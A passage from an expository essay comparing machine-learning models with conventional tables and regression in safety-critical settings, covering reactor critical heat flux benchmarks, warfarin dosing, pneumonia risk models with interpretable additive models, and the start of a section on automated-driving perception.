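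The measurements also contain errors. Experimenters usually pump water up an electrically heated tube and raise the power until the wall temperature jumps. Some early researchers watched for the tube to turn red, and at high flows the tube sometimes burned out before anyone could cut the power. When European laboratories tested nominally identical tubes around 1970, their results generally agreed to within 10 per cent, apart from two outliers that were later disqualified.

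The inputs to the current table are pressure, mass flux (the mass of water and steam passing through each square metre per second) and quality, which is roughly the share of that mass that is steam. Quality is negative when the water is below its boiling point. The table has 11,040 entries, one for each combination of 24 pressures, 20 mass fluxes and 23 qualities, all for a tube 8 mm in diameter. For a tube of diameter *D* mm, engineers multiply the entry by (*D*/8)^(−1/2), so the value for a 16 mm tube is 71 per cent of the entry.

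Groeneveld, Shan and colleagues (2007), in *The 2006 CHF look-up table*, describe how they filled it:

1. They collected 33,175 measurements and removed a quarter of them. The rejected points included duplicates, tests where the heat put in did not match the energy gained by the water, and 326 outliers that disagreed with most other data and with the previous table. This left 24,781.
2. They took the 1995 table, with some corrections, as a first estimate. It also supplied the values for conditions that nobody had measured.
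3. For each entry, they used the slopes of the first estimate to adjust nearby measurements to the exact conditions of that entry. They then replaced the entry with a weighted average, in which closer measurements counted for more.
4. The result was jagged for no physical reason, so they smoothed it by fitting straight lines through neighbouring entries. This also flattened a real feature, a steep fall in critical heat flux over a narrow range of quality, and they had to restore it.

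The table is fitted to data, like a network, but engineers can see what each entry is based on. The 2007 version has four levels of shading. Unshaded entries come directly from measurements, light grey ones come from calculations, and medium grey ones cover conditions that are often physically impossible. Black entries mark the limiting quality region, where the table's values fall steeply.

### One table, two errors

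Engineers can only compare the cooling table with measurements, because there is no formula to give an error bound as there was for the stopping-distance table. Groeneveld and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 38.92 per cent by one method and 7.10 per cent by another.

The larger figure is for known local conditions, and compares the measured heat flux with the table's value for the known quality at the point of failure. For the smaller figure, only the inlet conditions are known, so the quality has to be calculated from the predicted heat flux. If the table's first value is too high, the calculation produces too much steam, and the table usually gives a lower value for the resulting higher quality, which corrects most of the error. This effect is strongest in the limiting quality region, where the error is 60.8 per cent with known local conditions and 6.71 per cent with only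 inlet conditions.

The test method and data can affect a model's measured error more than the choice of model does. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the Bowring correlation, a British formula from 1972, using inlet conditions and only dryout tests within its valid range. They found an average error of 6.8 per cent. Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, used local conditions and a random sample of nearly the whole database, and found an average error of 100 per cent for the same formula. Even in the favourable 2025 comparison, Bowring's largest error was 626 per cent.

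### The Nuclear Energy Agency's benchmark

In 2022, the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), set up a task force on AI in nuclear engineering. Its first benchmark tests whether learned models can outperform the table. The NRC had published 24,579 of the tube measurements, and *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024) let participants divide these between training and testing as they liked. The organisers kept a separate set secret for a blind test.

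They also supplied a reference network, trained on 80 per cent of the data. It has five inputs, the table's three plus the tube's diameter and heated length. On the whole database, its root-mean-square error is 12.6 per cent, compared with 36.3 per cent for the table, and its mean absolute error is 8.0 per cent, compared with 19.8 per cent. (The specification swaps the labels on the table's two figures, which must be a mistake because a mean absolute error cannot exceed the root-mean-square error.) The network has about 8,500 parameters and is smaller than the table, so memory does not affect the choice between them, unlike in ACAS Xu.

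Larger errors require a larger margin. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a ratio of about 1.63 would cover 95 per cent of cases with the table, and about 1.22 would do so with the network, based on its errors on the 20 per cent of the data held back for testing. The lower ratio would in theory allow a third more heat from the same surface. The real gain in power would be much smaller, because more heat also produces more steam, which lowers the critical heat flux. Bowring's worst case also casts doubt on the assumption that large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution.

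By the deadline, 31 institutions had entered 48 models. About two-thirds were neural networks and nearly all the rest were based on decision trees, with one Gaussian process. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise*, presented preliminary results in September 2025:

| Data | Measurements | Error of the best learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Public database | 24,579 | A third to a fifth of the table's |
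| Blind test, within the public data's range | About 310 | A half to a third of the table's |
| Blind test, tubes wider than 16 mm | 219 | About half the table's |
| Blind test, mass flux above 8,000 kg/m²s | 34 | No comparison, as the table stops there |

The first row makes both the learned models and the table look better than they are, because it includes the models' training data and Groeneveld and colleagues built the table from nearly the same measurements. The second row is the fairest comparison, and it shows a large gain.

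All types of model were considerably less accurate outside the measured range. Neural networks lost the most accuracy in wide tubes, and tree-based models seemed to do better. A likely reason is that a tree-based model does not extend a trend, so beyond the last measurement it mostly repeats the value at the edge. Repeating that value can be unsafe, as it can with stopping distances. By the table's diameter rule, a model that repeats its 16 mm value for a 25 mm tube predicts a critical heat flux 25 per cent too high.

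Participants also had to vary one input at a time to show whether their models behaved sensibly. In one such test of a 6-metre tube, the table's value falls steadily from 1,258 kW/m² at a diameter of 2 mm to 445 at 16 mm, as its formula requires. The reference network starts at 658, drops to 305 at 5 mm, climbs to 450 at 8 mm, falls to 377 at 11 mm and reaches 484 at 15 mm. The network may still be closer to the measurements on average, but no known physics explains those ups and downs. Most submitted models showed no obvious overfitting, but the models disagreed widely wherever data were missing, even at conditions inside the overall range.

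Some of the network's gain over the table comes from an extra input, the heated length. In the 2026 study, the table's average error on held-out tube data was 20.0 per cent. A network with the same information (pressure, mass flux, quality and diameter) had an error of 13.8 per cent, and adding the heated length reduced it to 8.8 per cent, so the length accounted for more than 40 per cent of the total improvement. Le Corre and colleagues had advised against using the length without justification, because in a long tube it should have no direct effect on boiling at the far end, but almost all participants used it. The length is probably a proxy for something else about how the experiments were done.

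### Learning only the correction

A hybrid model keeps the conventional estimate and learns only how far it is from the measurements:

prediction = conventional estimate + learned correction

If the table gives 1,000 kW/m² and the measured value is 1,080, the network is trained to output the difference, 80. The conventional estimate already accounts for most of the physics, so the network has less to learn.

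Hybrids improve most on pure networks when data are scarce. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with only nine training points, in which the pure network had an error of 48.25 per cent, while hybrids based on the Biasi and Bowring correlations stayed below 6.40 per cent. The correlations alone do almost as well in this kind of comparison, with average errors of just under 7 per cent in the 2025 study. So training on nine points added little to the correlations' accuracy, but did not reduce it. With plentiful data, the best hybrid in the 2025 study reached 1.8 per cent. All these figures are for inlet conditions and cannot be compared with the table's 38.92 per cent.

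The same team chose not to use the Groeneveld table as the conventional estimate because the table already includes the measurements needed for testing. The 2026 study does use it, so its hybrid results for tubes look somewhat better than they should. Its results for fuel bundles don't have this problem because neither the table nor the networks used any bundle data.

Outside the range of its training data, a hybrid's correction can be wrong, like any other network output. *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019) describes a way to check this in advance, which is to train the model on data from one pressure range and test it at a pressure outside that range. Repeating this for many pairs of ranges shows where extrapolation works. Engineers could also limit the correction, say to 10 per cent of the table's value. The hybrid would then stay within 10 per cent of the table, but it could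 not fully correct the table where a larger correction is needed.

### From tubes to fuel bundles

Reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods with water flowing between them. Water mixes between neighbouring channels, grids that hold the rods in place disturb the flow, and some rods are hotter than others. None of this happens in a single tube, so the most relevant test so far is the 2026 study by Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues. They applied models trained only on tube data to 4,863 experiments with square bundles of 9 to 25 rods, and used a reactor analysis program called CTF to calculate the local conditions.

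| Method | Median error, tubes | Median error, bundles | Bundle tests with error above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-3 correlation | – | 24.5% | 49% |
| Bowring correlation | 32.5% | 36.9% | 65% |
| Groeneveld table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 46% |
| Network | 7.6% | 20.2% | 39% |
| Table plus learned correction | 6.9% | 15.5% | 29% |
| Bowring plus learned correction | 7.7% | 28.7% | 57% |
| Network, with heated length | 5.4% | 18.3% | 32% |
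| Table plus correction, with heated length | 5.1% | 21.8% | 43% |
| Bowring plus correction, with heated length | 5.5% | 20.6% | 41% |

In bundles, a learned correction still cuts the table's median error by about a third. But even the corrected table is less accurate in bundles than the plain table is in tubes, and its error exceeds 25 per cent in 29 per cent of the tests.

The models also ranked differently in bundles than in tubes. The table plus a correction that uses heated length had the lowest error in tubes, so a team choosing by tube test score would have picked it. In bundles it came fifth out of the six learned models and was barely better than the table alone. Hybrids were not always better than pure networks, and a correction added to the poor Bowring estimate left much of its error in place.

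Most of the bundle conditions were outside the region covered by the tube data used to train the models. Each input was within the range of the tube data in 67 per cent of cases, but the combination of inputs was within the region covered in only 49 per cent, or 36 per cent when heated length was included. The main cause was the diameter. Engineers calculate an equivalent diameter for a bundle from the shape of the channel between the rods, so this input doesn't mean quite the same thing as it did in training.

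All nine methods predicted too low more often than too high, which is the safe direction. The hybrid based on the table and local conditions was also the most consistent across pressures, flows and qualities, with a typical bias within 10 per cent nearly everywhere. This is good evidence that its advantage isn't confined to a few easy conditions.

This evidence is weaker for accidents. According to the NRC report, lookup tables have the greatest potential in predicting what happens when a reactor loses coolant, and such accidents can involve low pressure and low flow. Tube measurements are scarce at low flow with little steam, and at pressures of 0.2 to 0.5 MPa. The bundle comparison also has limited data under these conditions. CTF failed to reach a solution in 72 further tests, most of them at low flow, so the team had to exclude them.

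Much of the remaining error may come from wrong local conditions rather than from the critical heat flux model, and a better network cannot correct for them. In one bundle, changing a single coefficient for the mixing between channels shifted the safety ratio by more than 45 per cent.

Correlations fitted to a particular fuel design are also stronger competition for a learned model than the table or the public correlations. Le Corre and colleagues point out that reactor design and safety analysis still need these correlations, which are based on tests of that design over a limited range. Fuel vendors generally keep the effects of their spacer grids secret, so public data are not enough to determine whether a learned model that beats the 2006 table by a third would also beat a vendor's correlation for its own fuel.

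### Stating the uncertainty

A correlation usually comes with one error figure for its whole range, but some learned models can estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues compared three methods for making these estimates. The first is an ensemble, a group of networks trained from different random starting points, where the spread of their predictions is used as the uncertainty. The second is a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of possible values for each parameter instead of just one. The third stacks several Gaussian processes in layers.

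The researchers then checked whether the stated uncertainties were realistic. If a model gives a standard deviation of 5 per cent, about 68 per cent of measurements should be within 5 per cent of the prediction. The hybrid ensemble based on the Biasi correlation was the most accurate. The Bayesian networks had slightly larger errors, but their stated uncertainties matched the actual errors better. The layered Gaussian processes did worse on most measures.

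Such a check covers only measured conditions. All of that study's test data came from the same ranges as the training data, so the result doesn't show that the models would give a large uncertainty for an unfamiliar bundle. The networks in an ensemble can also all give the same wrong answer if they learned the same accidental pattern, such as the effect of heated length. The shading in the Groeneveld table is cruder, but it depends on whether anyone measured those conditions rather than on a model's estimate of its uncertainty.

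### What a regulator would need

Regulators are taking part in this work. The NRC provided the database and entered a neural network in the benchmark, and the French regulator entered a tree-based model. This gives them experience with the methods but does not mean they have approved them.

In 2024, Le Corre and colleagues expected a subgroup of the task force to define when a learned model is acceptable for a safety task, and planned guidelines to support licensing in the benchmark's second phase. That phase is meant to move from tubes to other shapes, uneven heating and finally fuel bundles. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data for Phase II* (Iskhakov, 2025) describes data collected for the uneven heating. The plans presented in September 2025 listed "Assessment for reactor safety analysis", with a question mark, as the last item for the bundle exercise.

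CTF already includes six learned models, so engineers can use them in calculations. Neither the benchmark nor the CTF study mentions a licensed safety analysis that relies on one. Such an analysis may exist, since vendors' methods are often confidential, but the published work is still research and comparison. That work covers calculations that support a reactor's limits, not software that controls a running plant, which has its own rules.

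Since 2019, the NRC has had a framework for judging models of critical heat flux. Reviewers essentially check whether the experimental data are suitable, whether the model was built logically, and whether its error was properly measured. A neural network could in principle meet these criteria. Going by the results so far, the applicant would need bundle tests of the actual fuel design that were not used in training, and would have to show how often the model overpredicts critical heat flux in each part of the operating domain. The analysis program would also need to reject combinations of inputs far from the data, as well as single inputs outside their range. The applicant should also be able to justify each input, which would be difficult for heated length.

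A car maker following Salay and Czarnecki's rule would keep the table or correlation here, because a conventional method with a sufficient margin is acceptable. A learned model's effect on reactor safety depends on how the operator uses it. If engineers always take the lower of the table's value and the network's, an error in the network can at worst reduce power output, and an accurate network will show where the table's limit is too high. If they instead use the network to justify a smaller margin and run the reactor at higher power, they bring in more revenue, but an error can damage fuel, so this use needs much stronger evidence.

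## Drug doses and pneumonia risk: when simple regression was preferred

Neural networks predicted the reactor measurements better than the standard table did, but results with patient records have been less consistent. In 2009, an international consortium trying to predict warfarin doses found that neural networks and other learned models were no more accurate than a linear formula, and published the formula. In a pneumonia project in the 1990s, neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients.

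### The warfarin formula

Warfarin prevents blood clots that can cause strokes and heart attacks. Too much causes bleeding, and too little lets clots form. Doctors monitor its effect with the INR (international normalised ratio), a measure of how slowly the blood clots, and usually aim for a value between 2 and 3. The right dose is hard to guess because one person may need ten times as much as another, as the Sanger Institute's *Could Genetics Improve Warfarin Dosing?* (2009) notes. *Revisiting Warfarin Dosing Using Machine Learning Techniques* (Sharabiani, Bress and colleagues, 2015) calls warfarin the leading cause of drug-related hospital admissions among older Americans.

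Doctors usually start patients on 5 mg of warfarin a day, or 35 mg a week, and adjust the dose over the following weeks as INR results come in. *Genetic information personalizes warfarin prescribing* (Land, 2009) reports that the standard dose suits about half of patients. To find a better starting dose, the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium (2009), in *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data*, used the records of 5,052 patients whose right dose was already known. It fitted its models to 4,043 of these patients and tested them on the other 1,009. The inputs included the genes CYP2C9, which affects how quickly the body breaks warfarin down, and VKORC1, which affects how strongly the patient responds to it.

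According to Sharabiani and colleagues, the consortium tried linear and polynomial regression, neural networks, regression trees, support vector regression (which ignores errors below a chosen size and can fit curves) and several other methods. Land counts 14 models and reports that linear regression and support vector regression tied for first. The consortium chose linear regression because clinicians strongly preferred it. The clinicians found it easier to understand, and it runs in a spreadsheet.

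The formula comes from a least-squares fit to the square root of the weekly dose *D*, because a few patients need very large doses. For a white patient without any of the listed gene variants or interacting drugs, it is

√*D* = 5.6044 − 0.2614 · (age in decades) + 0.0087 · (height in cm) + 0.0128 · (weight in kg)

For other patients, the formula adds or subtracts fixed amounts. For example, it subtracts 1.6974 for two copies of the VKORC1 variant and 0.5503 for taking the heart drug amiodarone. For a 70-year-old who is 170 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, √*D* is 6.28, so the dose is 39 mg a week. With two copies of the variant, √*D* falls to 4.58 and the dose to 21 mg. These numbers come from training, as a network's parameters do, but a pharmacist can check each one against what is known about the drug.

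On the held-out patients, the formula was wrong by 8.5 mg a week on average, as Truda and Marais (2019) report in *Warfarin Dose Estimation on Multiple Datasets with Automated Hyperparameter Optimisation*. That is about a quarter of a typical dose. The consortium also counted how many predictions were within 20 per cent of the right dose:

| Weekly dose the patient needed | 35 mg for everyone | Formula without genes | Formula with genes |
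|---|---|---|---|
| 21 mg or less | 0% | 33.3% | 49.4% |
| 49 mg or more | 0% | 7.2% | 24.8% |

These two groups made up 46 per cent of all patients. The formula is a clear improvement for them, but it still misses three-quarters of those who need high doses. Such errors would be unacceptable in an automatic brake, but doctors can accept them because the INR test works independently of the formula and shows within days whether the dose needs changing. The formula only has to provide a better starting point than giving everyone 35 mg.

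### Later comparisons on the same records

The consortium made its data public, so other teams could check whether a better learned model would have changed the choice. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms*, used 4,798 of the patients. They divided them at random into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, and repeated this 100 times. Six of their nine methods gave these results:

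| Method | Average error (mg/week) | Within 20%, all patients | Within 20%, low doses | Within 20%, high doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive regression splines | 8.84 | 46.4% | 21.4% | 38.5% |
| Bayesian regression trees | 8.87 | 46.0% | 22.5% | 38.9% |
| Support vector regression | 8.96 | 45.9% | 23.8% | 37.3% |
| Random forest | 9.05 | 45.3% | 20.0% | 36.4% |
| Linear regression | 9.28 | 44.0% | 17.2% | 32.6% |
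| Neural network | 9.82 | 41.3% | 22.4% | 32.0% |

The best method, adaptive regression splines, reduced the average error by 0.44 mg a week, less than half of one small tablet. It is also fairly easy to read because it joins straight line segments at points chosen from the data, much like the stopping-distance table.

The methods differed more for patients who needed unusual doses than they did on average. Support vector regression predicted the right dose for 24 per cent of low-dose patients, compared with 17 per cent for linear regression. A standard dose puts these patients at risk of bleeding, so this result is the best argument in the data against the consortium's choice. But support vector regression still got the dose wrong for three-quarters of them, so they would have needed the same blood tests with either method. Among Black patients, linear regression and a close variant of it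 did best.

Truda and Marais repeated the exercise with 5,741 patients from the consortium's data and with 4,621 South African patients, for whom they had no genetic information. Linear regression was among the best methods on both sets, and neural networks were among the worst. They also examined a 2018 study in which combinations of models had beaten single models. The combined models had received extra inputs, such as whether the patient had diabetes, and that study's researchers had tuned them on the whole data set, including the test patients, so Truda and Marais considered the result inconclusive.

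These comparisons did not use the best possible networks. Liu and colleagues used default settings, and Truda and Marais used a network with a single layer of 100 units. Better networks might have matched the other methods, but a large gain seems unlikely when nine quite different methods all have errors between 8.8 and 9.8 mg. Much of the remaining error probably comes from factors missing from the records, such as diet.

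Some studies report large gains. Cosgun, Limdi and Duarte (2011) used three learned models to predict doses for African American patients. Liu and colleagues report that the best of these, a random forest, explained 66 per cent of the variation, compared with 27 per cent for the consortium's formula in African Americans. The random forest also had many more genetic inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the method. In *Machine Learning Algorithm for Predicting Warfarin Dose in Caribbean Hispanics*, a random forest predicted a dose within 20 per cent of the right one for 81 per cent of patients. But the study had only 190 patients, which leaves about 38 for the test, and a different method did best among those who needed low doses.

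As a compromise, Sharabiani and colleagues combined a learned classifier with two linear formulas. The classifier predicts whether the patient needs more or less than 30 mg a week, and the corresponding formula then calculates the dose. The method used no genetic information and had an average error of 8.4 mg. A doctor can read both formulas but not the classifier that selects between them.

Most published warfarin dosing algorithms use regression. *Stable warfarin dose prediction in sub‐Saharan African patients* cites a review that found 433 such algorithms, of which 65 per cent used multiple linear regression and 7 per cent used neural networks.

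### What happened when doctors used a formula

A more accurate predicted dose doesn't necessarily help patients, since doctors correct the dose anyway. Clinical trials of whether it helps have had mixed results. In the European trial EU-PACT, 455 patients started on either a standard dose or one calculated with a formula that included genetic data. *Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases and Its Current Progress* reports that over the first 12 weeks, the formula group spent 67.4 per cent of the time in the target INR range and the standard group 60.3 per cent. The formula group also reached the range sooner, after 21 days instead of 29.

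The American trial COAG, published at the same time, found no benefit. Its control group got doses from a formula that used no genetic data, rather than a standard dose, so COAG tested only what the genetic data add, while EU-PACT tested the formula and the genetic data together. According to *Pharmacogenomics of CYP2C9*, EU-PACT also used a modified version of the consortium's formula, while COAG used a different one. COAG had more Black patients, and they did worse with the genetic formula, perhaps because the gene variants in it are rarer outside Europe.

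*Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* describes a third large trial, GIFT, in older people having a hip or knee replaced. Using genes to set the dose reduced the share of patients who had a major bleed, a clot, a dangerously high INR or died from 14.7 to 10.8 per cent. Three British clinics later introduced the method in routine care. *Implementation of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin with point-of-care genetic testing* reports that their patients spent 62.7 per cent of the time with their INR in range, compared with 55.3 per cent at similar clinics. This comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the clinics may have contributed.

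The trials are fairly good evidence for using a formula instead of a standard dose, and weaker evidence for adding genes to the formula. None of them compared linear regression with a neural network. But if using something as informative as a patient's genes has an uncertain effect on outcomes, any benefit from a 5 per cent smaller prediction error would be very hard to detect in patients.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

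The network did have an advantage in the pneumonia project. About one in ten patients in the data died. Hospitals want to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. Cooper and colleagues compared several methods of predicting the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

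Both papers measure accuracy by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one data set, neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another, the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

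Logistic regression is the equivalent of a linear formula for yes-or-no outcomes. It adds up a weighted score for the patient and converts it into a probability:

score = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A positive weight *β* means that the feature raises the risk, and a negative one that it lowers it.

The project also tested a method that produces if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its output. One of the rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

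If a hospital had used this rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied people with asthma the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by leaving asthma out of the inputs or training without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they had no way to find out what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received early, intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

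### Why the test didn't show the problem

Suppose that 5 per cent of the asthma patients in the training data died after intensive care, and that 20 per cent would have died at home. The network learns to predict 5 per cent. The held-out patients come from the same hospitals, so those with asthma also went to intensive care, and about 5 per cent of them died. The prediction therefore matches the test data, and the network's test score would get worse if a doctor corrected its output to 20 per cent.

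The records show the risk of death given the care that each patient received, but the hospital needs to know the risk if it sends the patient home. The two risks may be close for most patients, but they are far apart for people with asthma. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the first risk more precise. To measure the second directly, someone would have to send randomly chosen asthma patients home, which would be unethical.

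The heated length in the reactor benchmark may have been a similar case, because it improved predictions despite having no direct physical effect, but engineers could at least test those models on fuel bundles. In a 2017 talk, Caruana described an imaginary model trained on a million patients with a test AUC of 0.95, and asked whether it was safe to use. According to his slide, it was not, because an expert must first be able to understand and edit the model.

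### Additive models

Part of the accuracy that logistic regression loses comes from its straight lines. With a single weight for age, each extra year adds the same amount to the score, whether the patient is 30 or 80. The researchers in the 1990s worked around this by having doctors divide age into ten ranges, each with its own weight. Caruana and colleagues instead let an algorithm draw a curve for every input:

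score = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one input, which a doctor can view as a graph. Each *f*ⱼₖ covers a pair of inputs and appears as a coloured map. Because the model only adds these terms together, the graph for age shows everything that age contributes, except for what appears in the few maps that include age.

The algorithm first builds the single-input curves from many small decision trees, averaging the results over 100 random resamplings of the patients. It then ranks all possible pairs of inputs by how much each would reduce the remaining errors, and keeps the best ones. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs, giving 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model used 10 of them. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352. They also applied the method to a newer task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within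 30 days, using nearly 200,000 patients for training and 3,956 inputs.

| Method | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

This comparison does not include the neural network from the 1990s. If its AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, it was about 0.86, practically the same as the additive model with pairs. The additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when Caruana and colleagues gave it the doctors' ranges instead of exact values, so most of the improvement over logistic regression seems to come from the curves.

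The model again learned that asthma lowers the risk, and this time the graph made it obvious. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the predictions up or down overall. The graphs also showed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect these patterns have the same cause as the asthma one. The heart-rate graph had a strange shape because 91 per cent of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Whoever entered the data apparently used zero for every normal heart rate.

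Deleting a term may leave part of the pattern in the model. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs depend on which other inputs are in the model, since inputs that occur together share their effect. Wheezing is one of the 46 inputs, so if someone removed asthma from the data and retrained the model, the curve for wheezing might pick up part of asthma's effect.

A readable model can also be too large to check in full. A doctor can go through the 56 graphs of the pneumonia model in an afternoon. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues did not try to show them all. Instead, they looked at the six most important terms for each of three patients. This explains a single prediction quite well, but a harmful term that affects only a few people could go unnoticed among the thousands of others.

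### Logistic regression against machine learning in general

Two cases can't show how often simple regression is good enough. In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical predictions. Of the 282 comparisons in those studies, 145 had a low risk of bias, and in these the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning had a higher AUC on average, but those comparisons had flaws such as giving the two methods different inputs or validating the models badly. These flaws were similar to those in the 2018 warfarin study that Truda and Marais criticised.

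A later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacoepidemiology*, describes a dosing problem much like the warfarin one. Researchers predicted the dose of tacrolimus, a drug that prevents organ rejection, for 1,045 kidney transplant patients. Three machine-learning methods were as accurate as linear regression, and a neural network's average error was about 5 per cent larger than regression's.

Even when the average difference is zero, machine learning can do better on some data sets. The network's lead of 0.09 on the first pneumonia data set and the additive model's lead of 0.03 over logistic regression with nearly 200,000 patients were both large. Learned methods for tables have also improved since 2019. In 2025, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues presented TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, and reported that it beat carefully tuned tree-based models on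 data sets of up to 10,000 records. Many clinical data sets are that size, so a review done today might find that machine learning does better on average.

Simple regression is hardly competitive with neural networks on images. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues trained a neural network on about 128,000 photographs of the retina to detect eye damage from diabetes. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on nearly 10,000 new photographs. A logistic regression on the same photographs would need a weight for every pixel, and each weight would mean very little because the damage can be anywhere in the picture.

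A network and an additive model could work together on the pneumonia data. Several of the 46 inputs, such as whether there was fluid around the lungs, came from chest X-rays that a person had to read. A network could read the X-rays instead, and an additive model could combine its findings with the patient's age and blood tests. Doctors could check the network's findings against the X-ray and still see how the additive model used them. Salay and Czarnecki recommend the same kind of split for cars.

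### Rudin's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew a general rule from evidence of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Many researchers try to make a network acceptable by adding a second, simpler model that explains its outputs. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because a simpler model that always agreed with the network would make the network unnecessary.

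She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful, such as age or blood pressure, many different models are usually about equally good, and she expects at least one of them to be simple. In one of her examples, from criminal justice, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product with a secret formula. She proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an unreadable model if a readable one performs equally well. This is close to the decision gate for cars, except that Rudin accepts a trained model if people can read it.

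Varshney had made a related case in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). He compares using readable models to filling an airship with a gas that can't burn, because both remove a hazard instead of controlling it. He concedes that a readable model may score lower on test data that resemble the training data, but it lets people find and remove quirks of the data that would cause harm once conditions change.

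The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that proven accuracy should matter more in medicine than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they could rely on it because they had good evidence that it was effective. On this view, a neural network shown to help patients is acceptable even if nobody can understand how it works.

The comparison with drugs holds only if the evidence is of the same kind. A randomised drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug. A trial of the pneumonia network would eventually have exposed the asthma problem, which the test on hospital records could not do. But the researchers were choosing a model for a clinical trial, and they excluded the networks because the trial itself could have killed people. Drug developers reduce that danger with laboratory and animal studies before a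 trial. Reading a prediction model to see how it makes its predictions is one of the few checks available at that stage.

Another objection is that people may not notice errors even in a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had volunteers estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw how a simple model worked were worse at spotting its large mistakes than those who did not, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In the pneumonia project too, the researchers of the 1990s noticed the asthma rule, which contradicts basic medical knowledge, but did not recognise the similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain. A readable model therefore needs a reviewer who goes through it term by term and knows how the patients were treated.

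A hospital could also get some benefit from a network without fully trusting it. It would calculate each patient's risk with both the network and a reviewed additive model, and send the patient home only if both predicted a low risk. A mistake in the network, like the asthma rule, then could not send home anyone whom the additive model would have admitted. The hospital would admit more patients than with either model alone, which would cost money and expose some of them to infections they would not have caught at home.

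## Automated driving: functions that cannot be fully specified

In the pneumonia project, people read the X-rays for the models, but a self-driving car has to interpret images itself. Many times a second, it turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of road users and their positions. Engineers have no formula or table for this, so the case for machine learning is stronger here than for stopping distances or drug doses.

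### Why perception has no complete specification

Anti-lock brakes and stability control respond to the car's own motion, which physics describes well enough for a complete specification. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues argued that functions which respond to the car's surroundings cannot be specified completely. These functions have to interpret what the sensors detect and predict what other people will do, and the models they use will always be wrong in some situations, however good sensors and computers become.

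Some models are too simple. For example, airbag designers defined an accident as a certain acceleration. In one German court case, a pothole had produced the same acceleration, so the airbag opened and caused a crash. Engineers can at least study such a rule in advance, because someone has written it down. They can't do this for object recognition, because nobody can describe all existing objects. They have to generalise from samples, and even thousands of hours of video leave most driving situations unspecified.

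Spanfelner and colleagues consider an emergency brake that should act only when a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable. The engineers choose a radar sensor, so they have to define a vehicle as a pattern of radar reflections. A drinks can or a manhole cover may produce a similar pattern, because this radar doesn't measure height. A better sensor might recognise the can, but it could still mistake the dummy cars that developers use in tests for real ones, although they are harmless to hit. The engineers must also predict the collision. Physics alone lets them do this with certainty only a few hundred milliseconds ahead, so to brake any earlier they have to make assumptions about tyres, reaction times and other drivers.

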